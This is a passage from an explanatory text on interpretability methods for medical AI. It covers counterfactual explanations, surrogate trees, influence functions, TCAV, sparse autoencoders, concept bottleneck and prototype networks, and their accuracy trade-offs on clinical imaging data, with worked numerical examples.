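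A heatmap leaves even more for the reader to interpret, because it marks places without naming what is there. In the retina example, the attributions fell on a few spots that appeared to be lesions, and were positive around the edges and negative inside. Sundararajan and colleagues concluded that the network focuses on the boundary of a lesion. This is useful to know, since attributions in the corner of the photograph would have been alarming. But the map does not show whether the network responded to the boundary's sharpness, its shape or its contrast with the surrounding tissue, or why any of these should raise the grade. Patrício and colleagues warn that visual explanations often highlight the same regions whichever diagnosis they are meant to explain.

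Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their attribution method does not address how inputs interact or what logic the network uses. Attribution can still expose a bad reason for a prediction when each input is something a person can name, such as a word. They tested a network that sorts questions by the type of answer required, and attributions showed that it treated the word "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question, which is easy to recognise as a mistake. On a scan, the clinician first has to work out what the highlighted area contains, and may choose a feature that the network never used.

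## Explaining a trained network by examples, concepts and text

Attribution methods score every input, but a doctor cannot work out from those scores what change to the inputs would have cleared an alarm. Other post-hoc methods instead return an altered version of the case, a small set of rules, past cases, a named clinical sign, or a written reason.

### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation is a slightly changed version of the case that would have received a different output. Suppose a device uses the risk score max(0, a + 2b − 1) from the previous section and sounds an alarm when the score is above 0.5. A patient with raised lactate and low blood pressure scores 2. If this patient's blood pressure were normal, the score would be 0 and the alarm would stop, whereas normal lactate would only lower the score to 1 and the alarm would continue. The counterfactual explanation is therefore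 "if blood pressure had been normal, there would have been no alarm". Shapley values attributed a quarter of this patient's score to lactate, yet changing lactate would not switch the alarm on or off for any of the four possible patients.

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) turns the search for such a change into an optimisation. Unlike in training, the weights stay fixed, and the software adjusts the case:

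minimise over x′: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The patient is x, the altered patient is x′, the desired output is y′, and d measures the distance between x and x′. λ sets the size of the penalty for missing the desired output. The software raises λ in steps until the network's output for x′ is close enough to y′.

Suppose the desired score in the example is 0 and each changed sign adds 1 to the distance. With λ = 0.1, leaving the patient unchanged gives a loss of 0.1 × 2² = 0.4, while any change gives a loss of at least 1, so the software changes nothing. With λ = 1, the loss is 4 for the unchanged patient, 2 for normalising lactate, 2 for normalising both signs and 1 for normalising blood pressure, so the software changes only blood pressure.

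The result depends on how the developer measures distance. The 2017 paper suggests adding up the changes in all inputs, after dividing each by how much that input typically varies between people. This tends to concentrate the change in a few inputs. If a and b could take intermediate values and varied equally, the method would lower the score to 0.5 by reducing b alone, from 1 to 0.25. Minimizing ordinary straight-line distance would reduce a to 0.7 and b to 0.4, which is harder to put into words.

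Counterfactuals help the user predict how the output would change, but each one covers a single change. If the hospital raised the alarm threshold to 1.5, normalising either blood pressure or lactate would clear the alarm, and a screen that mentioned only blood pressure would make lactate look irrelevant. The 2017 paper warns against that inference and recommends showing several counterfactuals, which the software can find by starting the search from different random points. A counterfactual also describes how the device behaves rather than the course of the disease. A drug that raised the patient's blood pressure would silence this alarm whether or not the patient was recovering.

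### Drawing the altered scan

A scan has so many pixels that the smallest change that flips the network's output is often invisible. Engineers call such changes adversarial perturbations and use them to make networks produce wrong outputs. A doctor who saw two X-rays that look identical but have opposite outputs would learn that the network is fragile, but not which features its output depends on. According to the 2017 paper, these changes seem to flip the output because the altered images fall slightly outside the range of real ones.

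Later methods therefore add a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic images. *GANterfactual* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2022) used adversarial learning, in which one network produces images while another learns to tell them from real ones. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals* (Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues, 2025) used a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images.

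The software alters a photograph of a retina by adding noise up to the halfway point of the diffusion model's noise schedule and then removing it step by step. At each step, the diffusion model moves the image towards realistic retinas, the classifier's gradient moves it towards the target diagnosis, and a penalty keeps it close to the original photograph. After a little over a minute, the doctor sees what looks like the same eye with small haemorrhages added or removed. A weak penalty lets the software add large lesions and alter the blood vessels, while a strong one can leave traces of disease in an eye that is supposed to look healthy.

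Six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers correctly picked the generated photograph out of three 36 per cent of the time, close to the 33 per cent expected from guessing. Five ophthalmologists then graded photographs for diabetic eye disease and were right on 81 per cent of the real ones and 78 per cent of the generated ones. Both tests left out generated images that had failed to change the classifier's decision, and the second used only generated images that most participants had already taken for real, so the results show how good the images can be but don't measure how often the method succeeds.

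Making the pictures more realistic makes them less faithful to the network. With the ordinary classifier's gradients alone, the lesions added to healthy eyes were barely noticeable. Ilanchezian and colleagues therefore trained a second classifier to resist adversarial perturbations and combined the gradients of the two. The second classifier was less accurate, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on healthy and diseased eyes) of 74 per cent against 81 for the ordinary one. The lesions in the finished picture come partly from the diffusion model and the second classifier. The picture does flip the network's output, but the doctor cannot tell which of the visible changes were necessary unless somebody undoes them one at a time and runs the network again.

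### Fitting a small tree to the network

A surrogate model is a simple model fitted to the network's outputs instead of to the patients' true diagnoses. To build a decision tree as a surrogate, the developer runs the network on many cases, and an algorithm picks the questions that best separate the cases where the network raised an alarm from the rest. The user sees a short flowchart. The tree can cover every patient, whereas LIME fits a simple model around one patient.

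Knowing whether blood pressure is low is enough to predict the alarm at 0.5 correctly for all four kinds of patient. A one-question tree for the score itself would predict 0 for normal blood pressure and 1.5, the average of 1 and 2, for low blood pressure. If the four kinds of patient are equally common, this tree accounts for 82 per cent of the variation in the score.

Agreement figures like these depend on the mix of patients. Suppose the threshold is 1.5, so only patients with both signs set off the alarm. Of 100 patients, 80 have normal blood pressure, 15 have both signs and 5 have low blood pressure alone. The one-question tree agrees with the device on 95 of them but is wrong about all 5 with low blood pressure alone. A second question, about lactate, would fix this tree, but a network with dozens of inputs may need a tree too large to read. The 2017 paper describes the same compromise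 for simple models fitted around one case, which trade accuracy against readability and the range of cases they cover.

A decision tree lets the user predict how the network's output would change across many cases, provided the two agree on those cases. It is less reliable for identifying the evidence the network used. If raised lactate and low blood pressure always occurred together, a tree that used only lactate would agree perfectly with a network that used only blood pressure. Trees also suit laboratory values better than scans, because a rule about the brightness of one pixel means nothing to a radiologist.

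### Similar cases and influential cases

A device can also explain its output by showing other patients. The software runs every stored scan through the network and keeps the outputs of a late layer, a list of numbers called an embedding. It then compares the new scan's embedding with the stored ones, often by cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + … + uₙvₙ) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

Here ‖u‖ is the Euclidean length of u. The embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25 = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0. The doctor sees the few scans with the most similar embeddings, with their diagnoses if the archive has them.

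In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) used CT and MRI images to test how much of the embedding such a search needs. For one of two networks, searching with only the five strongest features of each image found matches with an average similarity of 0.954, against 0.976 for the full embedding of 1,536 numbers. They measured similarity with the embedding itself, so the result shows that the short search preserves the network's own grouping of images, which might differ from a doctor's. Their dataset excluded pathological cases, so they could not test whether the search would find patients with the same disease.

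Similar cases mainly help the user recognise a wrong output. If a device reports a pneumothorax and the closest stored scans show skin folds in healthy patients, the radiologist has a reason to doubt the finding. The scans do not show which shared features made the network treat them as similar, so they are of limited use for identifying the evidence behind an output. Ud Din and colleagues found that example-based explanations were associated with better results in several studies of clinicians, including on objective measures.

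A similar case may have had no effect on the network, and may not even have been in its training data. Influence functions estimate which training cases did affect an output. For a training case z, they approximate how a patient's score f(x) would change if the developer left z out and trained again:

change in f(x) ≈ (1/n) × ∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here n is the number of training cases, L(z) is the error on case z, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the network's weights, and H is a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training error curves. From right to left, the formula combines how strongly z pushed the weights, how far the weights would move in response, and how much that movement would change the patient's score.

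A model with a single weight, which it predicts for everybody, shows how good the approximation is. Trained on the values 0, 0 and 3 with half the squared error, it predicts their average, 1. Without the 3 it would predict 0, a change of −1. The formula estimates this change as (1/3) × (1 − 3) = −0.67, which is off by a third. With 300 training cases the estimate would be off by only about 0.3 per cent.

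The formula assumes that training ended at the bottom of a bowl-shaped error surface, which may not be true of a neural network. For a network with a million weights, H has a trillion entries, so software must approximate it too. The method produces a ranked list of training cases, and the only direct way to check the ranking is to retrain the network without some of them. The list can help a developer see why an output is wrong, for example if a mislabelled scan appears near the top. A clinician usually has no access to the training data and can do little with the list.

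### Testing for a concept that clinicians name

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) checks whether a trained network is sensitive to a property that people chose in advance. Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026) note in *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* that it does this without changing the network.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a retinal network uses microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in blood vessels. The developer collects photographs that show them and random photographs that do not, runs both sets through the network, and records the outputs of one layer. A linear classifier finds the flat boundary that best separates the two sets. The direction at right angles to this boundary, pointing towards the microaneurysm photographs, is the concept direction v. For any other photograph, with layer outputs h, the sensitivity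 is

S = ∇f(h) · v

This time the gradient is with respect to the layer's outputs. In a layer with two neurons, if v is (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient is (2, −1), then S = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. S is positive, so a small step in the microaneurysm direction would raise the disease score. The TCAV score is the share of diseased photographs for which S is positive. The developer repeats the procedure with random photographs in place of the microaneurysm set to see what scores arise by chance.

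A user might read that microaneurysms have a TCAV score of 0.8 for diabetic eye disease. This score identifies evidence by name, but it describes the network in general, so it does not show what counted in one patient's photograph. It counts positive sensitivities regardless of size, so 80 negligible effects in 100 photographs give the same 0.8 as 80 large ones. If all the microaneurysm photographs came from one camera, the concept vector v might represent the camera instead. Concept bottleneck networks, which the next section covers, compute the diagnosis from named concepts.

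### Searching the network for features

TCAV can test only the concepts that a developer thinks of. Single neurons are a poor place to look for others, because many respond to several unrelated things, as Nakka (2025), in *Mammo-SAE*, points out. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these responses. It rewrites a layer's outputs x as a longer list z, in which only a few entries, called features, are active at once:

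z = max(0, W₁x)

minimise ‖W₂z − x‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

W₁ and W₂ are tables of learned weights. The first term requires the features to reproduce the original outputs, and the second penalises activity, which leaves most features at zero. A person or another AI model then names each feature from the images that activate it most.

Nakka applied this to a network for mammograms, expanding 2,048 numbers at each image position to 16,384 features. Keeping as few as 10 features came close to restoring the network's original performance in several tests, and switching off more than 10 of the most relevant ones reduced it sharply. The classifier therefore depended on a small group of features, but it is less certain whether they have clear clinical meanings. For suspicious calcifications, 7 of the top 10 features were strongly active inside the area that experts had marked. But when Nakka converted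 feature maps into boxes and compared them with the marked areas, the best feature scored 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, and some scored close to zero. One background feature was active whether or not there was a calcification. Nakka takes this as evidence that the model partly relies on irrelevant areas, but a feature can be active without affecting the result. Switching off that feature alone would show whether it affects the result.

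Two projects used the medical AI model MedGemma to name features. In *MedSAE*, Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025) used it on features from a chest X-ray network. Wesp and colleagues tested their descriptions by showing a separate run of MedGemma the same images and asking it to pick the right description out of five. It chose correctly for 83 of 100 features from one network and 70 of 100 from another, where guessing would give 20. No clinician judged the descriptions, and Wesp and colleagues call expert evaluation a key next step. *A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* (2026) reports that pathologists have interpreted features themselves to audit and steer the pathology model Virchow2.

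Zafeiriou and colleagues tested how much their prostate cancer grading system depended on its named features. The system identifies Gleason patterns 3, 4 and 5, which describe increasingly abnormal gland structure. The researchers named 69 of its 2,048 features by matching them to structures that pathologists had outlined, then deleted those features before the grading step. This removed 98 per cent of pattern 3 findings and 90 per cent of pattern 5 findings, but only 49 per cent of pattern 4 findings. Deleting random sets of unnamed features, matched for number and activity, never removed more than 15 per cent. A pathologist who reads the named features therefore sees most of the evidence for patterns 3 and 5, and perhaps half of it for pattern 4.

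The grading network in that study learned from the sparse features, so the method is not purely post-hoc. To use it on a finished device, the developer would have to insert the autoencoder afterwards and accept some loss of information, which lowered the performance of Nakka's classifiers by less than 2 per cent. Retraining an autoencoder from a different random start can also produce different features. Over seven runs, the accuracy of five of the six structure maps hardly changed, but the AUC for comedonecrosis (dead tissue inside tumour glands) ranged from 0.72 to 0.86.

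Developers can also remove unwanted features. *EXPOSE* (Zafeiriou and colleagues, 2026) describes software that suppresses features linked to how a slide was acquired before predicting whether prostate cancer will return. The Mount Sinai model relied on similar features.

*SCALE* (Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues, 2026) uses sparse features to generate counterfactuals for whole microscope slides, where the evidence can be so widespread that a heatmap highlights everything. The software picks a feature associated with the target diagnosis, shifts the numbers representing selected tissue tiles towards a typical example of that feature, and generates the new tiles with a diffusion model. It then runs the edited slide through the same classifier. The average predicted probability of a tumour rose from about 0.02 to 0.72 after about 50 tiles were edited, and to 0.99 after about 140. The amount of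 editing needed varied widely. One change between prostate cancer patterns required editing about 1 per cent of the tissue, while changing a head-and-neck tumour's classification to virus-related required editing half of it.

Such edits help a user name evidence and predict changes in the output. In 58 of 60 assessments, pathologists judged the edited image a better match for the target diagnosis than the original, which confirms that the edited images show recognisable disease. The assessments do not isolate the cause of the change in output, because Qin and colleagues shifted the whole pattern of features at once. They did this because shifting a single feature often produced artefacts or unwanted changes.

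### Reasons written by language models

A language model can put a reason into sentences. It generates text one small piece at a time, and the probability of each piece depends on the input x and on the text so far:

p(w₁, …, wₙ | x) = p(w₁ | x) × p(w₂ | x, w₁) × … × p(wₙ | x, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

When one model produces both a diagnosis and a reason for it, the reason need not describe the computation behind the diagnosis, whichever order they come in. If the diagnosis comes first, it becomes part of the text the model continues from, so the model gives a reason that fits it, even if the diagnosis is wrong. If the reason comes first, it can influence the diagnosis, but so can parts of the scan that the reason leaves out.

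A separate language model can also write up the output of an existing network. It might receive the word "alarm" and the Shapley values, +1.5 for low blood pressure and +0.5 for raised lactate. It could then write, "The alarm reflects low blood pressure and raised lactate. Correcting either should clear it." The first sentence is a fair summary of the list, but the second is false for lactate. The list contains no information about what clears the alarm, so the language model could not have detected the error from it. The developer could have the software rerun the risk score for each "what if" question and pass on the result, but would still have to check that the text reported it correctly.

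Common measures of text quality do not catch such errors. Patrício and colleagues report that researchers evaluate generated captions for medical images with standard language metrics such as BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a reference text. "There is a pneumothorax" and "There is no pneumothorax" share most of their words. A high score means that the text resembles what doctors write, which is a form of plausibility. Medical models that read images and text can also change their answers when somebody rephrases the question, and *PSF-Med* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to study why. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that 22 clinicians trusted highlighted text most among four formats, although the format had no significant effect on their accuracy.

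Written reasons are well suited to helping users read the output correctly. The maker could add a sentence beside "CASE PROCESSED" explaining that the software has not ruled out disease, check it once and display it every time. Generated text may also include the supposed evidence, a predicted change or an error warning, but each is a separate output that can be wrong even when the diagnosis is right. A radiologist can check whether a named finding is present in the scan, but testing whether the network used it requires changing the input and running the network again.

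## Networks built to be interpretable

Before training a network, developers can also restrict what it can compute to make it readable. Wickramanayake, Hsu and Lee (2021), in *Towards Fully Interpretable Deep Neural Networks*, observe that most such designs end in a simple sum, to which each feature adds or subtracts points. The designs differ in what counts as a feature, which can be a named clinical sign, a resemblance to a past case or a single measurement.

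### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck network predicts named clinical signs from the scan and then predicts the diagnosis from those signs alone:

ŷ = f(g(x))

Here x is the scan, g(x) is a short list of concept values, and f turns the list into the output ŷ. The list is a bottleneck because it is f's only input.

Take a toy network that examines photographs of moles for melanoma using two concepts, irregular pigment and blue-white veil (a hazy, bluish film over part of the mole). For one photograph, g gives irregular pigment a value of 0.9 and the veil 0.2, where 0 means absent and 1 means present. The second step, f, has weights of 2 and 3 and a constant of −1.5:

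2 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.2 − 1.5 = 0.9

This raw score, or logit, becomes a probability through the logistic function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), which gives 0.71. Suppose the dermatologist sees that the "irregular pigment" is the shadow of a hair and sets its value to 0. The logit falls to −0.9 and the probability to 0.29. If she also changes the value for a veil that the network missed to 1, the probability rises to 0.82.

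Nobody can correct a heatmap this way, because no later step of the network uses it. Erasing a bright patch from the heatmap would leave the probability at 0.71. The dermatologist could black out the same patch in the photograph and run the network again, but that would also remove any veil in the patch, and the black square might itself affect the result. Testing a finished network for concepts, as TCAV does, doesn't solve the problem either. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that even if a combination of neurons predicts a concept well, it is unclear how to alter the neurons so that only that concept changes.

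They tried such corrections on a network that graded knee osteoarthritis from 0 to 3, using a dataset of 36,369 X-ray cases. Its ten concepts included bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. Replacing two predicted values with the radiologists' recorded values cut the typical error from over 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. Radiologists use these same signs to assign the grade, so the task suits a concept bottleneck unusually well. The corrected values came from the dataset and were applied in a fixed order, so the experiment does not show how well a busy clinician would choose what to correct.

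Whether a correction helps depends on how the developer trained the two steps. In independent training, f learns from the true concept values. In sequential training, it learns from the values that g predicts. Joint training adjusts both steps at once to minimise

error in the diagnosis + λ × error in the concepts

A small λ lets the network distort the concepts if that improves the diagnosis. When Koh and colleagues set λ to 0.01 for the knee X-rays, replacing predicted concepts with true ones made the grades slightly less accurate. The value labelled "bone spur" no longer tracked bone spurs closely. In such networks, a concept's value can also carry unrelated information, a fault called concept leakage.

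Corrections must also use the scale that f expects. Some bottleneck networks pass f raw concept scores instead of probabilities, and a raw score of 0 means that the concept is as likely to be present as absent. To mark a concept as absent in a bird-identification network of this type, Koh and colleagues therefore set its score to the 5th percentile of those seen in training. Passing probabilities to f made corrections simpler and more effective, but the error rate without corrections rose from 19.9 to 22.4 per cent.

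### Prototype networks

A prototype network bases its output on how closely parts of the image resemble parts of past cases. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced the best-known design, ProtoPNet, and tested it on photographs of birds and cars. Its convolutional layers turn an image into a grid of 7 × 7 cells, each described by a list of between 128 and 512 numbers. A prototype is a list of the same length. The network computes the squared distance d between the prototype and each cell and converts it to a similarity:

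s = log((d + 1)/(d + ε))

The small number ε prevents division by zero. If ε is 0.0001, a perfect match scores 9.2, a squared distance of 0.1 scores 2.4 and a squared distance of 1 scores 0.7. The network keeps the highest score in the grid for each prototype. It then multiplies each of these scores by a weight and adds the results for each diagnosis or species. In one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head scored 6.5 against a prototype head and the wing scored 4.4 against a prototype wing.

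During training, one term in the error pulls some part of each image towards a prototype of its own class, and another pushes the image away from the prototypes of other classes. The software then replaces each prototype with the nearest cell from a real training image of the same class, so that it can show the prototype to the user as a picture. Chen and colleagues prove that this replacement leaves a correct prediction unchanged if the prototypes move only slightly and the right class's score is far enough ahead. With ten prototypes per class, as in their experiments, the proof requires a lead of at least 14 points, so it does not cover predictions where the scores are close.

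*IAIA-BL* (Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021) adapted ProtoPNet to mammograms. The unchanged network appeared accurate, but it relied on parts of the image that had nothing to do with the diagnosis. A radiologist therefore marked the relevant part of the lesion's edge on a few training images, and the developers added a penalty for matches anywhere else.

The finished network, IAIA-BL, receives a section of a mammogram around a lesion that somebody has already found. It compares the section with 11 prototypes of three kinds of edge, which radiologists call margins: circumscribed (sharply defined), indistinct (blurred) and spiculated (with spikes radiating outwards). For each prototype, it averages the nine best matches in a grid of 14 × 14 cells. A weighted sum of these similarities gives a score for each margin type, and a second sum combines the three scores:

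m = −16c − 10i + 6s

probability of cancer = σ((m − 155)/100)

The letters c, i and s stand for the circumscribed, indistinct and spiculated scores. Each additional point on the spiculated score raises the odds of cancer by about 6 per cent. Each additional point on the circumscribed score lowers them by about 15 per cent, and each additional point on the indistinct score lowers them by about 10 per cent.

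A radiologist can compare these weights with medical knowledge, and readers can check them against published descriptions of the model. Moffett, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, write that an indistinct margin moderately increases the likelihood of cancer in IAIA-BL. In the equation, its weight is negative, though less so than the weight for a circumscribed margin. Readers can spot this discrepancy because each weight belongs to a named feature, whereas a similar mistake about an ordinary network would be very hard to catch.

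### One curve per measurement

Additive networks suit data such as blood tests and vital signs. Each input has its own small neural network, and the output is the sum of their results:

f(x) = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

The weights inside each small network are as hard to interpret as those in any other neural network, but this hardly matters because each small network has only one input. The developer can run it over the whole range of that input, such as heart rate, and plot the points it adds to the score at each value. Together, the curves describe the entire model, so a doctor can use them to work out any patient's score and predict how it would change if an input changed.

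Additive networks are limited because no input can alter the effect of another. In the earlier risk score, raised lactate counted only when blood pressure was low. If the four kinds of patient are equally common, the best additive version is the weighted sum that LIME fitted, −0.25 + 0.5a + 1.5b, which gives a patient with neither sign a negative risk. Adding a term for the pair fixes this, because the original score equals b + ab, which gives one point for low blood pressure and another if lactate is also raised. But 20 inputs form 190 pairs, which would add more charts than anyone will read. Additive networks, like surrogate trees, are of little use for scans.

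Swamy, Frej and Käser (2023) report in *The future of human-centric eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) is not post-hoc explanations* that researchers have used additive networks to personalise treatment for COVID-19 patients, but that these networks take extra effort to develop and may be less accurate. Swamy and colleagues propose a different design, InterpretCC, which selects a few groups of inputs for each patient and passes only those to specialised sub-networks. They describe its explanation as accurate with 100 per cent certainty because the sub-networks receive nothing else. The explanation is accurate for the sub-networks, but the layer that selects the groups may use an input that it then leaves out, so that input could still influence the result.

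### Weights that change with the patient

Self-explaining neural networks (SENN) keep the sum but let its weights vary from case to case:

f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + θ₂(x)h₂(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x)

The values h₁ to hₖ represent concepts, which experts can supply or the network can learn. A second network computes the weights θ₁ to θₖ from the same input, so irregular pigment might have a weight of 2 for one patient and 0.5 for the next. The weighted sum explains each output exactly, but a dermatologist can't apply the weights for one mole to another. Training discourages abrupt changes in the weights, so similar cases should have similar explanations.

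The concepts a network learns on its own may not match the ones doctors use. Koh and colleagues trained a SENN on the knee X-rays and tried to recover the radiologists' ten concepts from its internal values. The typical error was 0.68, the same as for an ordinary network and higher than the 0.53 for a concept bottleneck.

B-cos networks apply a related idea to every neuron. A B-cos neuron multiplies the usual weighted sum by a measure of how well the input's pattern matches the pattern of the weights:

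output = (w · x) × |cos(x, w)|^(B−1)

Here w has length 1, cos is the cosine similarity used earlier to compare scans, and B is a number that the developer chooses. With B = 2 and weights of 0.6 and 0.8, the input (3, 4) has exactly the same pattern as the weights and gives an output of 5. The input (5, 0) is just as long, but its weighted sum is 3 and its cosine is 0.6, so the output is 1.8. Training therefore pushes the weights towards patterns that occur in the images.

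For any one image, the cosine is fixed, so each neuron computes a weighted sum, and so does the whole stack of neurons. The software can therefore draw a heatmap whose values add up exactly to the score, but the heatmap is valid only for that image. For example, with the input (5, 0), the second input has an effective weight of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. At that weight, raising the second input to 5 would lift the output from 1.8 to 4.2. The output actually rises to 6.9, because the cosine increases too.

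### Where the readable part ends

For scans, the interpretable part of a concept or prototype network is built on top of an ordinary neural network. To find out why the concept detector gave irregular pigment a score of 0.9 in the toy example, the dermatologist would need a heatmap or another post-hoc explanation of the detector.

In the knee study, a standard convolutional network detected the concepts, and a small three-layer neural network predicted the grade from them. Koh and colleagues tried replacing those three layers with a single weighted sum, which a radiologist could have read. Accuracy before any corrections was about the same, but corrections helped less, and the researchers could not explain why.

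Prototype networks calculate similarity scores with an explicit formula, but the lists of numbers they compare come from ordinary convolutional layers. A radiologist who sees that a lesion scores highly against a spiculated prototype cannot tell whether the network matched the spikes, the brightness or the texture. Two patches with similar numbers may also look different to a person. ProtoPNet was designed not to need post-hoc explanations, but *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) addresses this problem with a method for explaining its prototypes after training.

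The prototype-based design also does not ensure that the evidence is medically relevant. Barnett and colleagues measured what share of the area that most strongly matched the prototypes lay inside the lesion. It was 51 per cent for the original ProtoPNet, about the same as for heatmaps of an ordinary network, and 94 per cent for IAIA-BL. However, only 41 per cent of the area for IAIA-BL lay on the part of the margin that the radiologist had marked as relevant.

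### Does readability cost accuracy?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University who helped develop ProtoPNet and IAIA-BL, argued in 2019 that developers should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes settings and build interpretable models instead. Rudin argued that this need not reduce accuracy, because simple and complex models often perform about equally well when the inputs are meaningful measurements, and because developers who can see how a model reaches its predictions can find and fix its faults. Barnett and colleagues, including Rudin, add that a model that relies on the right medical features is more likely to work on new patients.

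There is also a mathematical reason why a bottleneck might help. Koh and colleagues analysed a simple linear case with many training examples, in which the diagnosis depends on the scan only through the concepts. They compared the extra error that comes from having to learn from limited data:

extra error with bottleneck / extra error without ≤ ((k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²)/(σ_Y² + σ_C²)

Here k is the number of concepts, d is the number of inputs, and σ_Y² and σ_C² are the amounts of noise in the diagnosis and in the concepts. With 10 concepts, 1,000 inputs and equal noise, the bottleneck has at most about half the extra error. If the diagnosis is ten times as noisy as the concepts, the bottleneck has at most a tenth of the extra error. If the list of concepts omits something that matters for the diagnosis, the result does not apply and the bottleneck can make the network less accurate.

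The knee X-ray results fit this account. The typical error was 0.418 of a grade for the sequential and joint concept bottlenecks and 0.441 for a standard network. A sequential bottleneck also matched the standard network's accuracy with about a quarter of the training data. On bird photographs, which had 200 species and 112 concepts, the best bottleneck was wrong 19.9 per cent of the time and the standard network 17.5 per cent. ProtoPNet lost up to 3.5 percentage points of accuracy on birds or gained up to 2.9, depending on the underlying network.

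In the most direct recent test on medical data, Moffett and colleagues compared the breast-mass model, IAIA-BL, with ProtoPNet and an ordinary network, VGG-16. All three used the same type of convolutional layers and were trained on mammograms from Duke University. They were then tested on images from Emory University and from iCAD, a company that sells detection software. The table gives the AUC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

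| Task and source of test images | IAIA-BL | ProtoPNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin type, Duke | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Margin type, Emory | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Spiculated or not, iCAD | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Cancer, Duke | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Cancer, Emory | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.80 |

Elsewhere, the paper gives different values for two of these figures, 0.84 for IAIA-BL on cancer at Emory and 0.92 for VGG-16 on margins at Duke. The 0.84 has the same confidence interval as the Duke result, so it is probably a copying error.

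IAIA-BL never beats the ordinary network in this table, but the Duke test had only 78 images and the Emory test 103, too few to establish such small differences. Moffett and colleagues also compared the models after setting each one's threshold so that it missed fewer than 20 per cent of the cancers at Duke. At Emory, IAIA-BL and VGG-16 each missed 1 of 27 cancers, but IAIA-BL wrongly flagged 65 of 76 benign images and VGG-16 flagged 43. On the iCAD images, IAIA-BL caught 398 of 447 cancers and VGG-16 caught 312. Only two iCAD images were benign, too few to tell whether the extra detections came with more false alarms.

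IAIA-BL's better reasoning did not carry over to new hospitals as hoped. Its accuracy on cancer fell slightly more at Emory than that of VGG-16, even though at least 92 per cent of its strongest matches were inside the lesion area at both new sites. Its AUC for recognising indistinct margins at Emory was 0.50, so one of the three scores in its explanation was no better than chance there. Part of the drop may come from the labels, because one radiologist labelled the margins at Duke and several did at Emory, and radiologists often disagree about margins.

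Bottleneck models did better in an earlier experiment by Koh and colleagues, who pasted each bird species onto one type of background for training and switched the backgrounds for testing. The standard network was then wrong 63 per cent of the time and the best bottleneck models 48 per cent. Concepts helped here because birds with the same wing colour appeared against many backgrounds. They would help less if the concept itself looked different at another hospital, as margins may have done at Emory.

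These studies support Rudin's claim for tasks that doctors already define by a list of signs, such as grading a knee. For cancer in breast masses, the results are consistent with either no loss of performance or a loss large enough to matter. The ordinary networks in these comparisons are all old designs. In *Explainable AI for Clinical Risk Prediction*, Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu (2023) recommend asking whether a simpler or readable model would perform as well as any proposed clinical model. Developers of mammography software have rarely been able to answer that question. Moffett and colleagues cite a 2023 review in which only one of 90 models, IAIA-BL, was interpretable by design.

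### Labels and retraining

A concept bottleneck needs training images labelled with concepts as well as diagnoses. Labelling ten concepts on 36,369 knee X-rays from scratch would take more than 360,000 judgements. The knee dataset already contained these labels, but most public collections of breast images don't record the margin type. Koh and colleagues suggest that extra labels can be worthwhile where new patients are hard to recruit, since a network with good concepts may need fewer scans.

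Restricting a network to named categories can also mean discarding data. Of the 1,136 lesion images collected at Duke, 579 showed lesions with obscured margins, which are little help in judging whether a lesion is cancerous, and 41 showed lesions with a rare type of margin. Barnett and colleagues excluded all of these, more than half of the images, and IAIA-BL has no category for such lesions.

The labels also reflect the judgement of whoever made them. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect agreement. IAIA-BL reached 0.74 with the one radiologist who had labelled its margins, while earlier studies found 0.48 to 0.65 among radiologists. The network may therefore have learned one person's habits along with the general meaning of the terms. Detailed markings took less work, since the radiologist marked the relevant edge on only 30 images according to Barnett and colleagues,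 or 15 according to Moffett and colleagues.

Some newer concept networks avoid manual labels by using a large model, pretrained on images and text, to score how well a scan matches a phrase such as "blue-white veil". These scores serve as the concept values. Somebody still has to check that a high score indicates a veil and not something that often appears alongside one, which requires at least some labelled scans.

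A hospital could add occlusion to a finished device, but only the maker can add these designs, by changing the network and retraining it. The computing is modest (IAIA-BL took 50 hours on one graphics processor), but the new network's accuracy has to be tested again.

### What the user sees and can do

A device with a concept bottleneck could show a dermatologist a short list: irregular pigment 0.9, blue-white veil 0.2, probability of melanoma 0.71. She could compare each sign with the photograph, change a score and see the new probability at once. If the device also showed the weights, she could predict the effect of changing a score before doing it. The list would not help her predict the effect of taking the photograph in different light, because that depends on the earlier layers, which she cannot interpret.

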